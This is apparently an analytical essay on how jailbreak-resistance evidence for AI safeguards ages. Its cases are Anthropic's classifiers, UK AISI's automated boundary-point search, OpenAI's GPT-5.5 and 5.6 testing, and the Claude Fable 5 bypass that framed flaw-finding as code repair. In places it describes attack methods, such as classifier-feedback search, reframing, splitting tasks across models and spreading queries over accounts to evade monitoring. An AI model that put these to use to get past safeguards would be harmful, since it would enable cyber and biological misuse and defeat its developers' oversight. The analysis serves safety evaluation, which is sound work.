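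Despite how the table looks, the final version's clean result is weak evidence that it resists universal jailbreaks better than its predecessors. If it were no better than the oldest version, and jailbreaks answering all eight questions turned up at random at the oldest version's rate of four in 695,000 queries, the expected number in 198,000 queries would be 1.14. The chance of finding none would be e^(−1.14), or about 32%. For high-risk jailbreaks, the expected number would be 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The assumption is crude, because red teamers learn as they go, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and half the questions between campaigns.

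The zero for the two-stage version leaves out universal jailbreaks that expert red teamers found outside the bounty, using substantial effort and automated tools, which Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote. The abstract of the *Constitutional Classifiers++* paper on the ICLR conference's website calls the two-stage version "production-grade", while the later text uses that label for the version with the probe. Readers therefore need to check which version is meant by the claim that no attack on the "production-grade" system got all eight questions answered.

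Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions, but when they report finding none, they count only jailbreaks that worked on all eight. The one high-risk jailbreak against the final version worked on at least six, so it would arguably qualify under their stated definition.

### The automated attack of February 2026

Before February 2026, people had found every known universal jailbreak for these classifiers, sometimes with automated help. That month, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an attack that a program could carry out by itself. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that gradually improves a piece of text until the classifier stops flagging harmful questions that come after it. The search needs less access than most other black-box attacks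 because the only feedback it uses is whether the system blocked each attempt.

The institute ran the search against two commercial systems, the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 against biological misuse on 27 November 2025 and the classifier that OpenAI used to screen biology requests to GPT-5 on 6 and 7 November. Davies and colleagues then tried the resulting text on harmful biology questions that the search had not used, and scored each answer by the technical details it contained.

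| | Claude Sonnet 4.5's classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries used by the search | about 660,000 | about 800,000 |
| Cost of the search | about $330 | about $210 |
| Average score before the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 attempts, averaged over questions | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with basic prompting strategies added | 68% | not reported |
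| Best score with those strategies | 80.4% | not reported |

The "basic prompting strategies" are simple ways of getting a fuller answer, such as asking again. The averages leave out attempts that produced no answer and would be lower if they included them. The scores also measure detail, so 68% doesn't mean that 68% of the requests succeeded. The two columns aren't a fair comparison of the companies, because Anthropic supplied the questions for one test and the institute wrote those for the other.

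Anthropic confirmed that this was the first fully automated black-box attack it knew of to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, and that the jailbreak would have qualified as universal in its bounty programme. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten GPT-5's input classifier without starting from a human-written jailbreak. The search defeats only the classifier. Davies and colleagues got past the main models' refusals with a simple jailbreak that people had found, and they regard this step as the easy part of the attack.

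### How much skill and access the attack needed

The $330 covers the queries but not the labour. Davies and colleagues spent months developing the method, and they withheld the attack text, the code and some details of the algorithm. According to UK AISI's summary for general readers, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help.

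The institute also had the advantage of accounts exempt from bans. The search triggers the classifier a great many times, and Davies and colleagues expect that these flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account.

They also note that Anthropic designed the system to resist less skilled attackers, who have smaller query budgets, less time and more trouble implementing such a method. This matches the aim Sharma and colleagues set out in 2025, to stop a model from giving non-experts the abilities of experts. A failure against a government team of specialists therefore doesn't show that the classifiers fail against less skilled attackers.

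But this point defends Anthropic's claim only while the text stays private, because using it mostly means pasting it in front of a question. Davies and colleagues found that a text developed on a single question also worked on a wide range of others. However, a developer who obtains a leaked text can train the classifier to recognise it, and Anthropic's early analysis suggested that training on such texts may help catch new ones of the same kind.

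### What failed and what stood

UK AISI introduces its result by noting that people had attacked the classifiers for over 3,700 hours, with one full success. Those hours come from the public demonstration in February 2025, when the classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. UK AISI attacked a later system, on a different model and a different subject, so it wasn't retesting the same safeguard.

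The institute probably didn't attack the final version from January 2026 either. The classifiers it attacked were dated 27 November 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues began their trial of the final version on live traffic four days later, on 1 December. Neither team says which version was running on 27 November. The institute's result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the newest system. Anthropic's own preliminary analysis also suggests that classifiers based on probes may resist this kind of search better.

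The narrowest claim from 2025, that the invited red teamers found no universal jailbreak in the prototype, is still accurate as a record of what happened. Within a week, people using known techniques had disproved the suggestion that the practical version would also stop universal jailbreaks, so the automated attack wasn't needed to refute it.

Anthropic had also argued that the jailbreaks that get past its classifiers take far more effort to find. This held up fairly well for human attackers. In the later bounty on separate input and output classifiers, the four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions took an average of 27 hours each to find, by the finders' own count. The institute's search needed 25,000 to 30,000 queries to beat a small OpenAI model prompted to act as a simple classifier, and more than twenty times as many to beat Anthropic's classifiers. But for someone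 who already has a working copy of the search, finding another jailbreak takes a few hundred dollars rather than hours of human work.

This part of the change looks like the evidence really going out of date. The method draws on older research into image classifiers, but specialists took months to make it work on language models, and random trial and error failed even against the simple classifier. Anthropic can hardly be faulted for not running it in early 2025. Sharma and colleagues had warned that new attack strategies would emerge, and Anthropic had recommended using other defences alongside the classifiers.

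The institute's result can go out of date too. Davies and colleagues told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and both reproduced it and began work on countermeasures. The scores are for the systems of November 2025 and don't measure how well the attack would work against their replacements.

### Monitoring across many interactions

A classifier that judges each exchange separately can't take into account the thousands of similar attempts before it. Each decision, even a correct one, gives the search program a little information, and the program can keep searching after a finished text is blocked. Davies and colleagues therefore doubt that better classifiers alone can prevent the attack, although they list some measures that might slow it down. One is to choose at random between two similar classifiers for each request, which makes the decisions less consistent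 and so less informative. They didn't test the search program against classifiers that behave very randomly.

The search is conspicuous, so the institute recommends "batch-level monitoring", its term for looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions. As a rough estimate of how much this could add, suppose a search makes *Q* queries, a fraction *f* of them trigger the classifier, and the developer bans an account after *b* flags. The attacker then needs about *f* × *Q* / *b* accounts. With 660,000 queries, half of them flagged, and a ban after 100 flags, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. A ban after ten flags would raise that to 33,000. The fraction and ban limits are illustrative, but even 3,300 accounts would be a serious obstacle for the less skilled attackers Anthropic has in mind.

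None of the tests described here measured this protection. Anthropic switched off its usual responses for the public demonstration, and the institute's accounts were exempt from bans. A developer who wants to rely on monitoring would need someone to run the complete attack from ordinary accounts and report how many queries got through before the system detected and blocked the attacker. If that number is usually well below what the search requires, the defence works against that attacker.

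The test would also have to be adaptive. An attacker who expects monitoring can spread the queries over many accounts and several months, or mix them with harmless traffic. A ban doesn't erase the attacker's progress, because they keep the half-finished text and can continue from a new account. The developer should count queries across all the accounts that one attacker controls, and check whether the monitoring links those accounts. It should also report how many biology students and legitimate researchers the monitoring flags by mistake, because a developer can easily set a strict limit on flags if it doesn't count the innocent users who are locked out.

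Even good results on all of this would cover only the search for a jailbreak. Someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person may make too few queries to form a pattern, so a developer would need separate evidence about how quickly it finds and blocks jailbreaks already in circulation.

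## OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6: testing a safeguard that keeps changing

In 2026, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse while the company was still changing them. The institute had beaten GPT-5's biology classifier in November 2025, and it now found universal jailbreaks for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. By the time these results came out, OpenAI had altered the systems the institute had attacked.

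### Six hours for GPT-5.5

By late April 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's risks and safety tests, says it was released with the company's "strongest set of safeguards to date". The model was capable enough for the safeguards to matter. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it completed the institute's simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in two of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, but the institute estimates that a human expert would still need about 20 hours to complete the break-in.

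The institute's experts also developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks that the model carries out on its own. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute tried to check the final version, but a configuration issue stopped it from doing so, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports.

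The six-hour figure therefore applies to a version that OpenAI had replaced, and the institute had no result for the replacement. The updates may have made universal jailbreaks much harder to find, or they may have stopped only the one the institute reported. Neither outlet explains the configuration issue, so it isn't evidence against the safeguards. But the institute's tests don't show that the updates solved the problem, or that the six-hour figure still holds for the final version.

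### The safeguards around GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 followed on 9 July 2026 as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in descending order of capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol resists jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 without the surrounding safeguards. Most of the improvement therefore had to come from those safeguards.

The main addition was a set of activation classifiers, which read the numbers a model computes while it writes, much like the probe in Anthropic's newest system. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the answer pauses while a second check decides whether to block it. All three models also have a fast classifier that sends conversations about biology or cybersecurity to a "safety reasoner", a language model that judges whether an answer breaks the rules. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the combined monitoring caught 94.8% of the biology cases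 and 80.6% of the cyber cases. OpenAI estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models.

OpenAI trains the activation classifiers separately for each model, and Luna has none. A test of Sol is therefore only indirect evidence about Terra and even weaker evidence about Luna. OpenAI doesn't say which of the three models the institute attacked.

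### What 700,000 hours of computing found

OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes a model dozens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI argues in the card's description of likely attackers that an attacker who must find a new jailbreak at each step needs far more effort and gets worse results from the model.

To find universal jailbreaks, OpenAI ran several kinds of automated search for a total of more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running 1,000 Nvidia A100 processors for 29 days. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could complete 10.0% of the tasks, and none after OpenAI added further protections.

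The 10.0% figure depends heavily on task length. Suppose that each task takes 200 steps, that the safeguards judge each step independently and that one block ends the attempt. The unblocked model completes 83.0% of tasks, so the jailbreak would have to get past the safeguards on about 98.9% of steps to complete 10.0%. On 20-step tasks that the unblocked model also completes 83.0% of the time, the same jailbreak would succeed about 67% of the time. Real safeguards don't judge steps independently, but a jailbreak that rarely succeeds on long tasks can still succeed often on short ones.

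The later 0% covers only one jailbreak, which OpenAI already knew about when it designed the fix. OpenAI doesn't report results from a new search for jailbreaks in the repaired system. It had also given the 700,000-hour figure for the preview period in an earlier card, so most of that computing was probably used on versions that OpenAI later changed.

### What outside testers found

Four private organisations and UK AISI also attacked the safeguards before launch.

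| Testers | Access | Time or effort | What they found | State at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated search | Internal | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Best jailbreak completed 10.0% of tasks | Same jailbreak completed 0% |
| Four private organisations | The safety reasoner's written reasoning, live classifier decisions and a connection that behaved like the product | More than a month, from 3 June | OpenAI gives no count | OpenAI reports that it addressed every finding |
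| UK AISI | The safety reasoner's written reasoning, live classifier decisions and the exact wording of the policy | Several rounds, with jailbreaks often developed within hours | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI had worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, and the institute expected more |

OpenAI confirms in the card that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round up to that point. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, and didn't appear to reduce its performance on public cyber benchmarks. After each report, OpenAI changed the system and the institute attacked it again. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of rounds, the hours spent on each or the changes made between them, so outsiders can't tell whether the jailbreaks were becoming harder to find.

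A few hours of expert work produced such jailbreaks, while the best one from the automated search completed only a tenth of the tasks. The comparison is loose, because the two efforts may have tested different versions and OpenAI gives no success rate for the institute's jailbreaks. Still, a large computing budget was evidently no substitute for skilled people attacking the system. A developer that reported only the automated search and the 0% after the fix would have given a much more reassuring picture.

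### OpenAI's reply about access

OpenAI points out that real attackers wouldn't have the access it gave its testers. An ordinary user whose request fails has to guess which layer stopped it and why. The institute's testers could read the safety reasoner's explanation, compare it with the exact policy and see at once how each classifier had labelled the next attempt. OpenAI gave the private organisations similar help, which it says let them probe likely weak points far more systematically than they could have through the ordinary product.

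This is a good reason not to read "within hours" as the time a criminal would need. OpenAI also expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to discover. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's July test found no universal jailbreak in Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000, which fits this aim.

As with the attack on Anthropic's classifiers, the reply is weaker once a jailbreak exists, because someone who is given the finished jailbreak may not need the extra access. The institute's results are therefore a poor estimate of how soon an outsider would find a jailbreak, but better evidence that jailbreaks existed. OpenAI could measure the value of the access by giving equally skilled teams the same system and the same number of hours, but giving only some of them the internal information.

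### Do longer attack times mean longer-lasting results?

UK AISI has used the time its experts need to break a system's safeguards as a rough measure of their strength across many systems. The first edition of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and still the latest, compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested for biological misuse. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

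The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 isn't directly comparable with this series, because it concerns cyber misuse. Xander Davies of the institute reported in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Compared with those 10 minutes, six hours for cyber requests may be considerable progress. Attack times also ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours across recent models from different companies. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric".

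Safeguards have still improved, and AISI attributes this mostly to the effort that companies put into building and testing them. It found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation).

But attack time measures the work required on the test date, and new methods can reduce it. Let *e*(*a*) be the expert time needed to make method *a* work against a fixed system. The time-to-jailbreak at date *t* is then

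*E*(*t*) = the minimum of *e*(*a*) over all *a* in *A*(*t*),

where *A*(*t*) is again the set of public methods, and *e*(*a*) includes any work needed to turn a general method into a working attack. Since *A*(*t*) only grows, *E*(*t*) can fall or stay level, but it cannot rise unless the developer changes the system.

In the institute's comparison, for example, the expert broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes partly because someone had already published an attack that worked on them. Without it, the expert might have needed hours. If someone had published the seven-hour attack on the second system the day after the institute finished, that system might also have taken only 10 minutes to break until its developer responded. The 40-fold difference therefore reflects which attacks had been published as well as the strength of the safeguards.

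A large group of attackers can also put in many hours of work in little calendar time. If 100 people with the necessary skill each spent two hours a week on a system, they would put in seven hours of work in about six hours, and 70 hours in about two and a half days. This estimate is too pessimistic for most systems, because people duplicate each other's failures and few have the institute's skill, but it shows why a tenfold increase in the effort required may not add months of protection against a large group. Davies also reports that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress, so an hour of work doesn't represent a constant level of skill, even for the same team.

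### What an old result is worth after a fix

Each time OpenAI repaired GPT-5.6 after a round of testing, it created a system the institute had not yet attacked, so earlier results, good or bad, did not directly apply to it.

If the old jailbreak has a success rate of zero on the repaired system, *M*(*t*) could still be high, because *M*(*t*) is the success rate of the best available attack across all methods, and the retest covers only one. Learning how high *M*(*t*) might be requires searching for attacks on the new version.

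Changes don't always make safeguards stricter. OpenAI acknowledges that its cyber safeguards hinder some legitimate users and plans to keep reducing this effect. It gives verified security researchers more permissive settings and can move suspicious accounts to more restrictive ones. Several versions are therefore in use at once, and a test result for one may not hold for the others.

Old results still provide some evidence about how well a developer's repairs usually work. For example, if the institute had found universal jailbreaks in each of three rounds, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating from a short record, would put the chance of finding one in a fourth round at (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. The rule assumes that nothing important changes between rounds, and OpenAI was trying to improve the safeguard between them. But the institute's experts, who knew the details,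 also expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

To address this problem, OpenAI promised to run automated red teaming continuously while GPT-5.6 was in use, and to reproduce reported jailbreaks, fix them and test again. In August, it added to the system card results from GPT-Red, an attacking model that improves by practising against other models. GPT-Red is strongest at prompt injection, so its results are less informative about misuse by users. Continuous testing can shorten the time between a change and the next test, but outsiders can't use it to judge the current system unless OpenAI publishes the results with dates and versions.

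OpenAI continued this approach with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its safety overview describes regression tests, which repeat jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and new rounds of automated red teaming with the company's latest attacking models. The regression tests can catch old weaknesses that have returned, and the new rounds may find previously unknown ones.

OpenAI had changed the safeguards again by then. It had concentrated on the classifiers around GPT-5.6, and for Astra it put more work into the model's own refusals. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the comparison is biased towards Astra if the test set includes jailbreaks that testers kept because they had worked on Sol. A fairer test would give the same attackers equal time to develop new jailbreaks against each model.

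## Claude Fable 5: a clean result disputed within days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and reported that red teaming had produced no universal jailbreak of its cyber safeguards. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls after learning of a bypass of those safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the model. The bypass was narrow, so it didn't contradict the red-teaming result, but it showed how little that result covered. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter cyber classifier, and Anthropic loosened other restrictions in August and September.

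### The evidence at launch

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted organisations that defend important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models shows why ordinary users got extra safeguards. On a test of writing exploits for Firefox, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model Anthropic had previously offered to everyone. Like the newest Constitutional Classifiers, Fable 5's cyber safeguards combine a probe and a classifier. When they block a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead.

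In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company puts the red teaming before launch at thousands of hours, shared among the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff. The statement gives no breakdown. The system card describes these tests of the cyber safeguards:

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
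| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions, then partial success on multi-step tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on UK AISI's automated search | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
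| 10a Labs | Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 |

If a day means eight hours of one person's work, the listed human effort comes to a little over 1,100 hours, and most of it went into attacking Opus 4.8. Anthropic's launch post cites the bounty of over 1,000 hours as evidence about Fable 5's classifiers without mentioning the substitution of Opus 4.8. The two systems shared a classifier but had different probes, because a probe has to be trained on the model it reads. Participants also had no programming access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and couldn't go back to an earlier point in a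 conversation after a block.

The private bounty did target Fable 5, but it was too small to add much evidence. At the public bounty's rate of two jailbreaks in 100,000, the expected number in 2,000 submissions would be 0.04, and the chance of finding none would be 96%. Even if Fable 5 were ten times easier to break, the chance of finding none would still be 67%. These figures assume that a submission in one programme is equivalent to an attempt in the other, which may not be exactly true.

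Two of the tests show the same contrast between static and adaptive attacks. The unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on the launch safeguards, and none produced a harmful answer. UK AISI took only a few hours to find a jailbreak for the same safeguards that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and warned against using its interim results to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other systems.

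Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand only several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it disclosed in the launch post that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. In the same post, it limited the outside organisations' clean result to long tasks that the model carries out by itself. The statement three days later dropped that limit and claimed that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Whether UK AISI's jailbreak for single questions would have counted as universal depends on how the term is defined and on the jailbreak's success rate, which the institute didn't give.

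### From release to suspension

Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed he had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he used several AI agents and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said he had bypassed the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers.

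That distinction matters because UK AISI had also found that refusals were the easy part of its earlier attack on Anthropic's classifiers. But Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product. It also cited a review of recent usage that found no successful bypass leading to dangerous content, and outsiders can't inspect the review's data.

The government acted on a different finding, from researchers at Amazon. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) describes it, drawing on a blog post by Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report. Fable 5 refused to look for security flaws in code, but it produced patches when the researchers presented the work as ordinary repair. A patch reveals where the flaw is, so an attacker could use the same method to find flaws. The method required only ordinary access to the model and very little skill,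 although the researchers did some manual work to turn the output into test scripts.

The White House learned of the report partly through a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of the export controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The controls barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

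### How serious was the bypass?

The administration cited national security. It feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use the abilities that the safeguards restrict, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic says the directive gave no details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

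Anthropic bases its case mainly on a comparison with weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The statement of 12 June had described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known but had not mentioned this code.

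If the comparison is right, the Amazon researchers obtained nothing that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere. But the comparison doesn't show the most that an attacker could obtain with the technique. Weak and strong models can both find easy flaws, and they differ only on harder code. To measure that difference, Anthropic could have applied the technique to flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. The redeployment post states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but the comparison it describes covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

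Results in the system card give Anthropic some indirect support. On a test of finding flaws in open-source software without hints, Mythos 5 caused at least a crash in 80.0% of targets, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8. This gap is far smaller than the one on the Firefox exploits, so a bypass that only helps attackers find flaws gives them less of the model's advantage than one that gets it to write exploits.

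Moussouris also thought the government had overreacted. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she argues that defenders need to ask AI models for this kind of help. She was one of about 100 security professionals who signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models weren't uniquely good at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own test results. The signatories worked for many companies, so the objection didn't come only from Anthropic, but Moussouris had seen the report at Anthropic's invitation.

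The government still had reason to worry. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to block vulnerability discovery because it can help attackers as well as defenders, and a simple change of framing got past them. An official who learned this three days after launch could reasonably ask what else the tests had missed. But evidence may not have been the only influence on the decision. According to Kahn, an unnamed source suggested to Axios that the administration distrusted Moussouris politically and that her involvement had inflamed the dispute.

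### What a narrow bypass does to a claim about universal ones

Anthropic hadn't claimed that nobody could jailbreak Fable 5, which the Amazon finding would have refuted. Its system card already described narrow jailbreaks, including one that was arguably more serious than Amazon's. Trajectory Labs had obtained a working Firefox exploit, though it took days of work and came from Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards.

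A narrow bypass does not refute the universal claim. Let *r*(*a*) be the share of harmful cyber tasks that technique *a* unlocks. The claim is that *M*(*t*), the highest *r*(*a*) of any known technique, is low, and adding a technique with a small *r*(*a*) does not raise it.

But attackers can combine techniques. Let *U*(*t*) be the share of tasks that at least one public technique unlocks. If ten techniques each unlock a different tenth of the tasks, *M*(*t*) is 10% while *U*(*t*) is 100%. Switching techniques takes more effort than using a single universal jailbreak, and some attacks would fail because of that extra effort. Even so, "no universal jailbreak" becomes less reassuring as narrow jailbreaks accumulate, and a developer that reports only the broadest technique will miss the rise in *U*(*t*).

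A narrow bypass is also indirect evidence that a universal one may exist. Suppose an observer had put the chance that experts could quickly find a universal jailbreak at 20%, and expected an easy narrow bypass to turn up within days in 90% of systems that weak. If one would also turn up that quickly in 70% of stronger systems, the Amazon report should raise the estimate to 24%. If one would turn up in only 30% of stronger systems, the estimate should rise to 43%. The percentages are illustrative, but they show that the disagreement is about how often stronger systems have easy narrow bypasses. Anthropic maintained that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, and on that view the report was little cause for alarm.

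The finding weakened the impression that getting past the safeguards was always hard. The system card's summary describes breaking them as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Elsewhere, Anthropic had stated its aim more carefully, as making jailbreaks either narrow or very resource-intensive. The Amazon bypass was narrow and took few resources, so it is more consistent with that aim than with the summary.

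People had been rewording refused requests for years, so the method was already available on the day of the launch. The tests probably missed it because their tasks covered exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and worms, and taking over a target system. A red team working through that list had little reason to check whether the model would reveal a flaw while repairing it. The June result therefore had this gap from the start, and the three days do not measure how long the result stayed valid.

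### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government on a classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick confirmed this publicly, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Like OpenAI's repeat of an old jailbreak on GPT-5.6, this test covers only a known technique. The redeployment post doesn't state how many attempts were made or how much their wording varied. According to the post, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's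 opinion, and it doesn't include testing hours, methods or success rates.

The fix inconveniences ordinary users, because the new classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the first version too restrictive. Moussouris had predicted this kind of trade-off when she wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass without making the model worse for defenders.

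The version that testers attacked before launch was thus in public use for about three days. The pre-launch results were probably still a fair guide to how well the July version resisted cyber misuse, since the main change made the classifier stricter. But retraining can open new gaps while closing old ones, so FAR.AI's separate test in mid-July was better evidence about the version people were then using. That test also found no universal jailbreak.

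### Fewer biology blocks in August

At launch, Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose this broad restriction so that it could release the model before a more precise classifier was ready. It narrowed the restriction on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related diversions to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Users could ask about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted.

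Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. The announcement doesn't give attack success rates, the hours spent on red teaming or any results from outside testers.

An 85% drop in diversions could come entirely from better recognition of harmless questions, which would give attackers nothing, or partly from a more permissive boundary. Anthropic had explained in June that a wide safety margin helps against jailbreaks because a request that slips slightly past the classifier is still likely to be harmless. By that reasoning, a narrower margin leaves less room for error unless the classifier has become accurate enough to compensate. Only an adversarial test of the new version could show whether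 attackers had gained anything.

The bounty, UK AISI's work and the other June tests in the table all concerned cyber misuse, so they provided almost no evidence about biological misuse even before the change. This matters because Anthropic believes Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help with biology that they couldn't find elsewhere.

### Fable 5.1 and the permitted discovery of flaws

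On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, a more capable model with different cyber rules. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) states that anyone may use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code.

Less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic allowed the main behaviour that the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to get. Having the model find a flaw in source code no longer counted as a jailbreak, and the 99% block rate described blocking that the company no longer wanted to do. A change of rules can make an old test result inapplicable even if nobody invents a new attack. It can also lower the measured attack success rate without making the model any less useful to attackers, because testers stop counting some answers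 as successful attacks.

Anthropic published new robustness results with this release. It updated its automated attacker's test set, removing two tasks and adding seven, and ran the new set on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It found the two models comparably robust. Because Anthropic tested both on the same tasks, the comparison doesn't rely on an old score from a different test.

The outside testers named in that part of the card are private organisations. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained useful information on two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. In 24 scenarios with flawed code, the attacker got the model to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs demonstrating them, both of which the new rules allow. It obtained no working exploits.

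Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing and sent over 6,500 requests. It reported 11 candidate jailbreaks. According to the system card, none was a universal jailbreak or a complete exploit by Fable 5.1 alone. In one, the model had found and patched a flaw, which was permitted. In the other ten, the testers split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the missing parts.

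Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. It could have tested this by giving those models the same tasks on their own, as it did with the flaws in the Amazon report, but in the card it states this only as an expectation. The four sessions also show how permitted answers can combine into a harmful result, which a test that scores each request separately would miss.

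| Change | Adversarial results published with it | What still applied from June |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July: stricter cyber classifier | Over 99% of attempts with the Amazon technique blocked, and CAISI's opinion as reported by Anthropic | Most cyber results, as indirect evidence |
| 7 August: narrower biology restrictions | No figures in the announcement | The cyber results, as before; they had never covered biology |
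| 1 September: Fable 5.1 and new cyber rules | Automated attacks and tests by three private organisations | No result directly, because the model and the rules had both changed |

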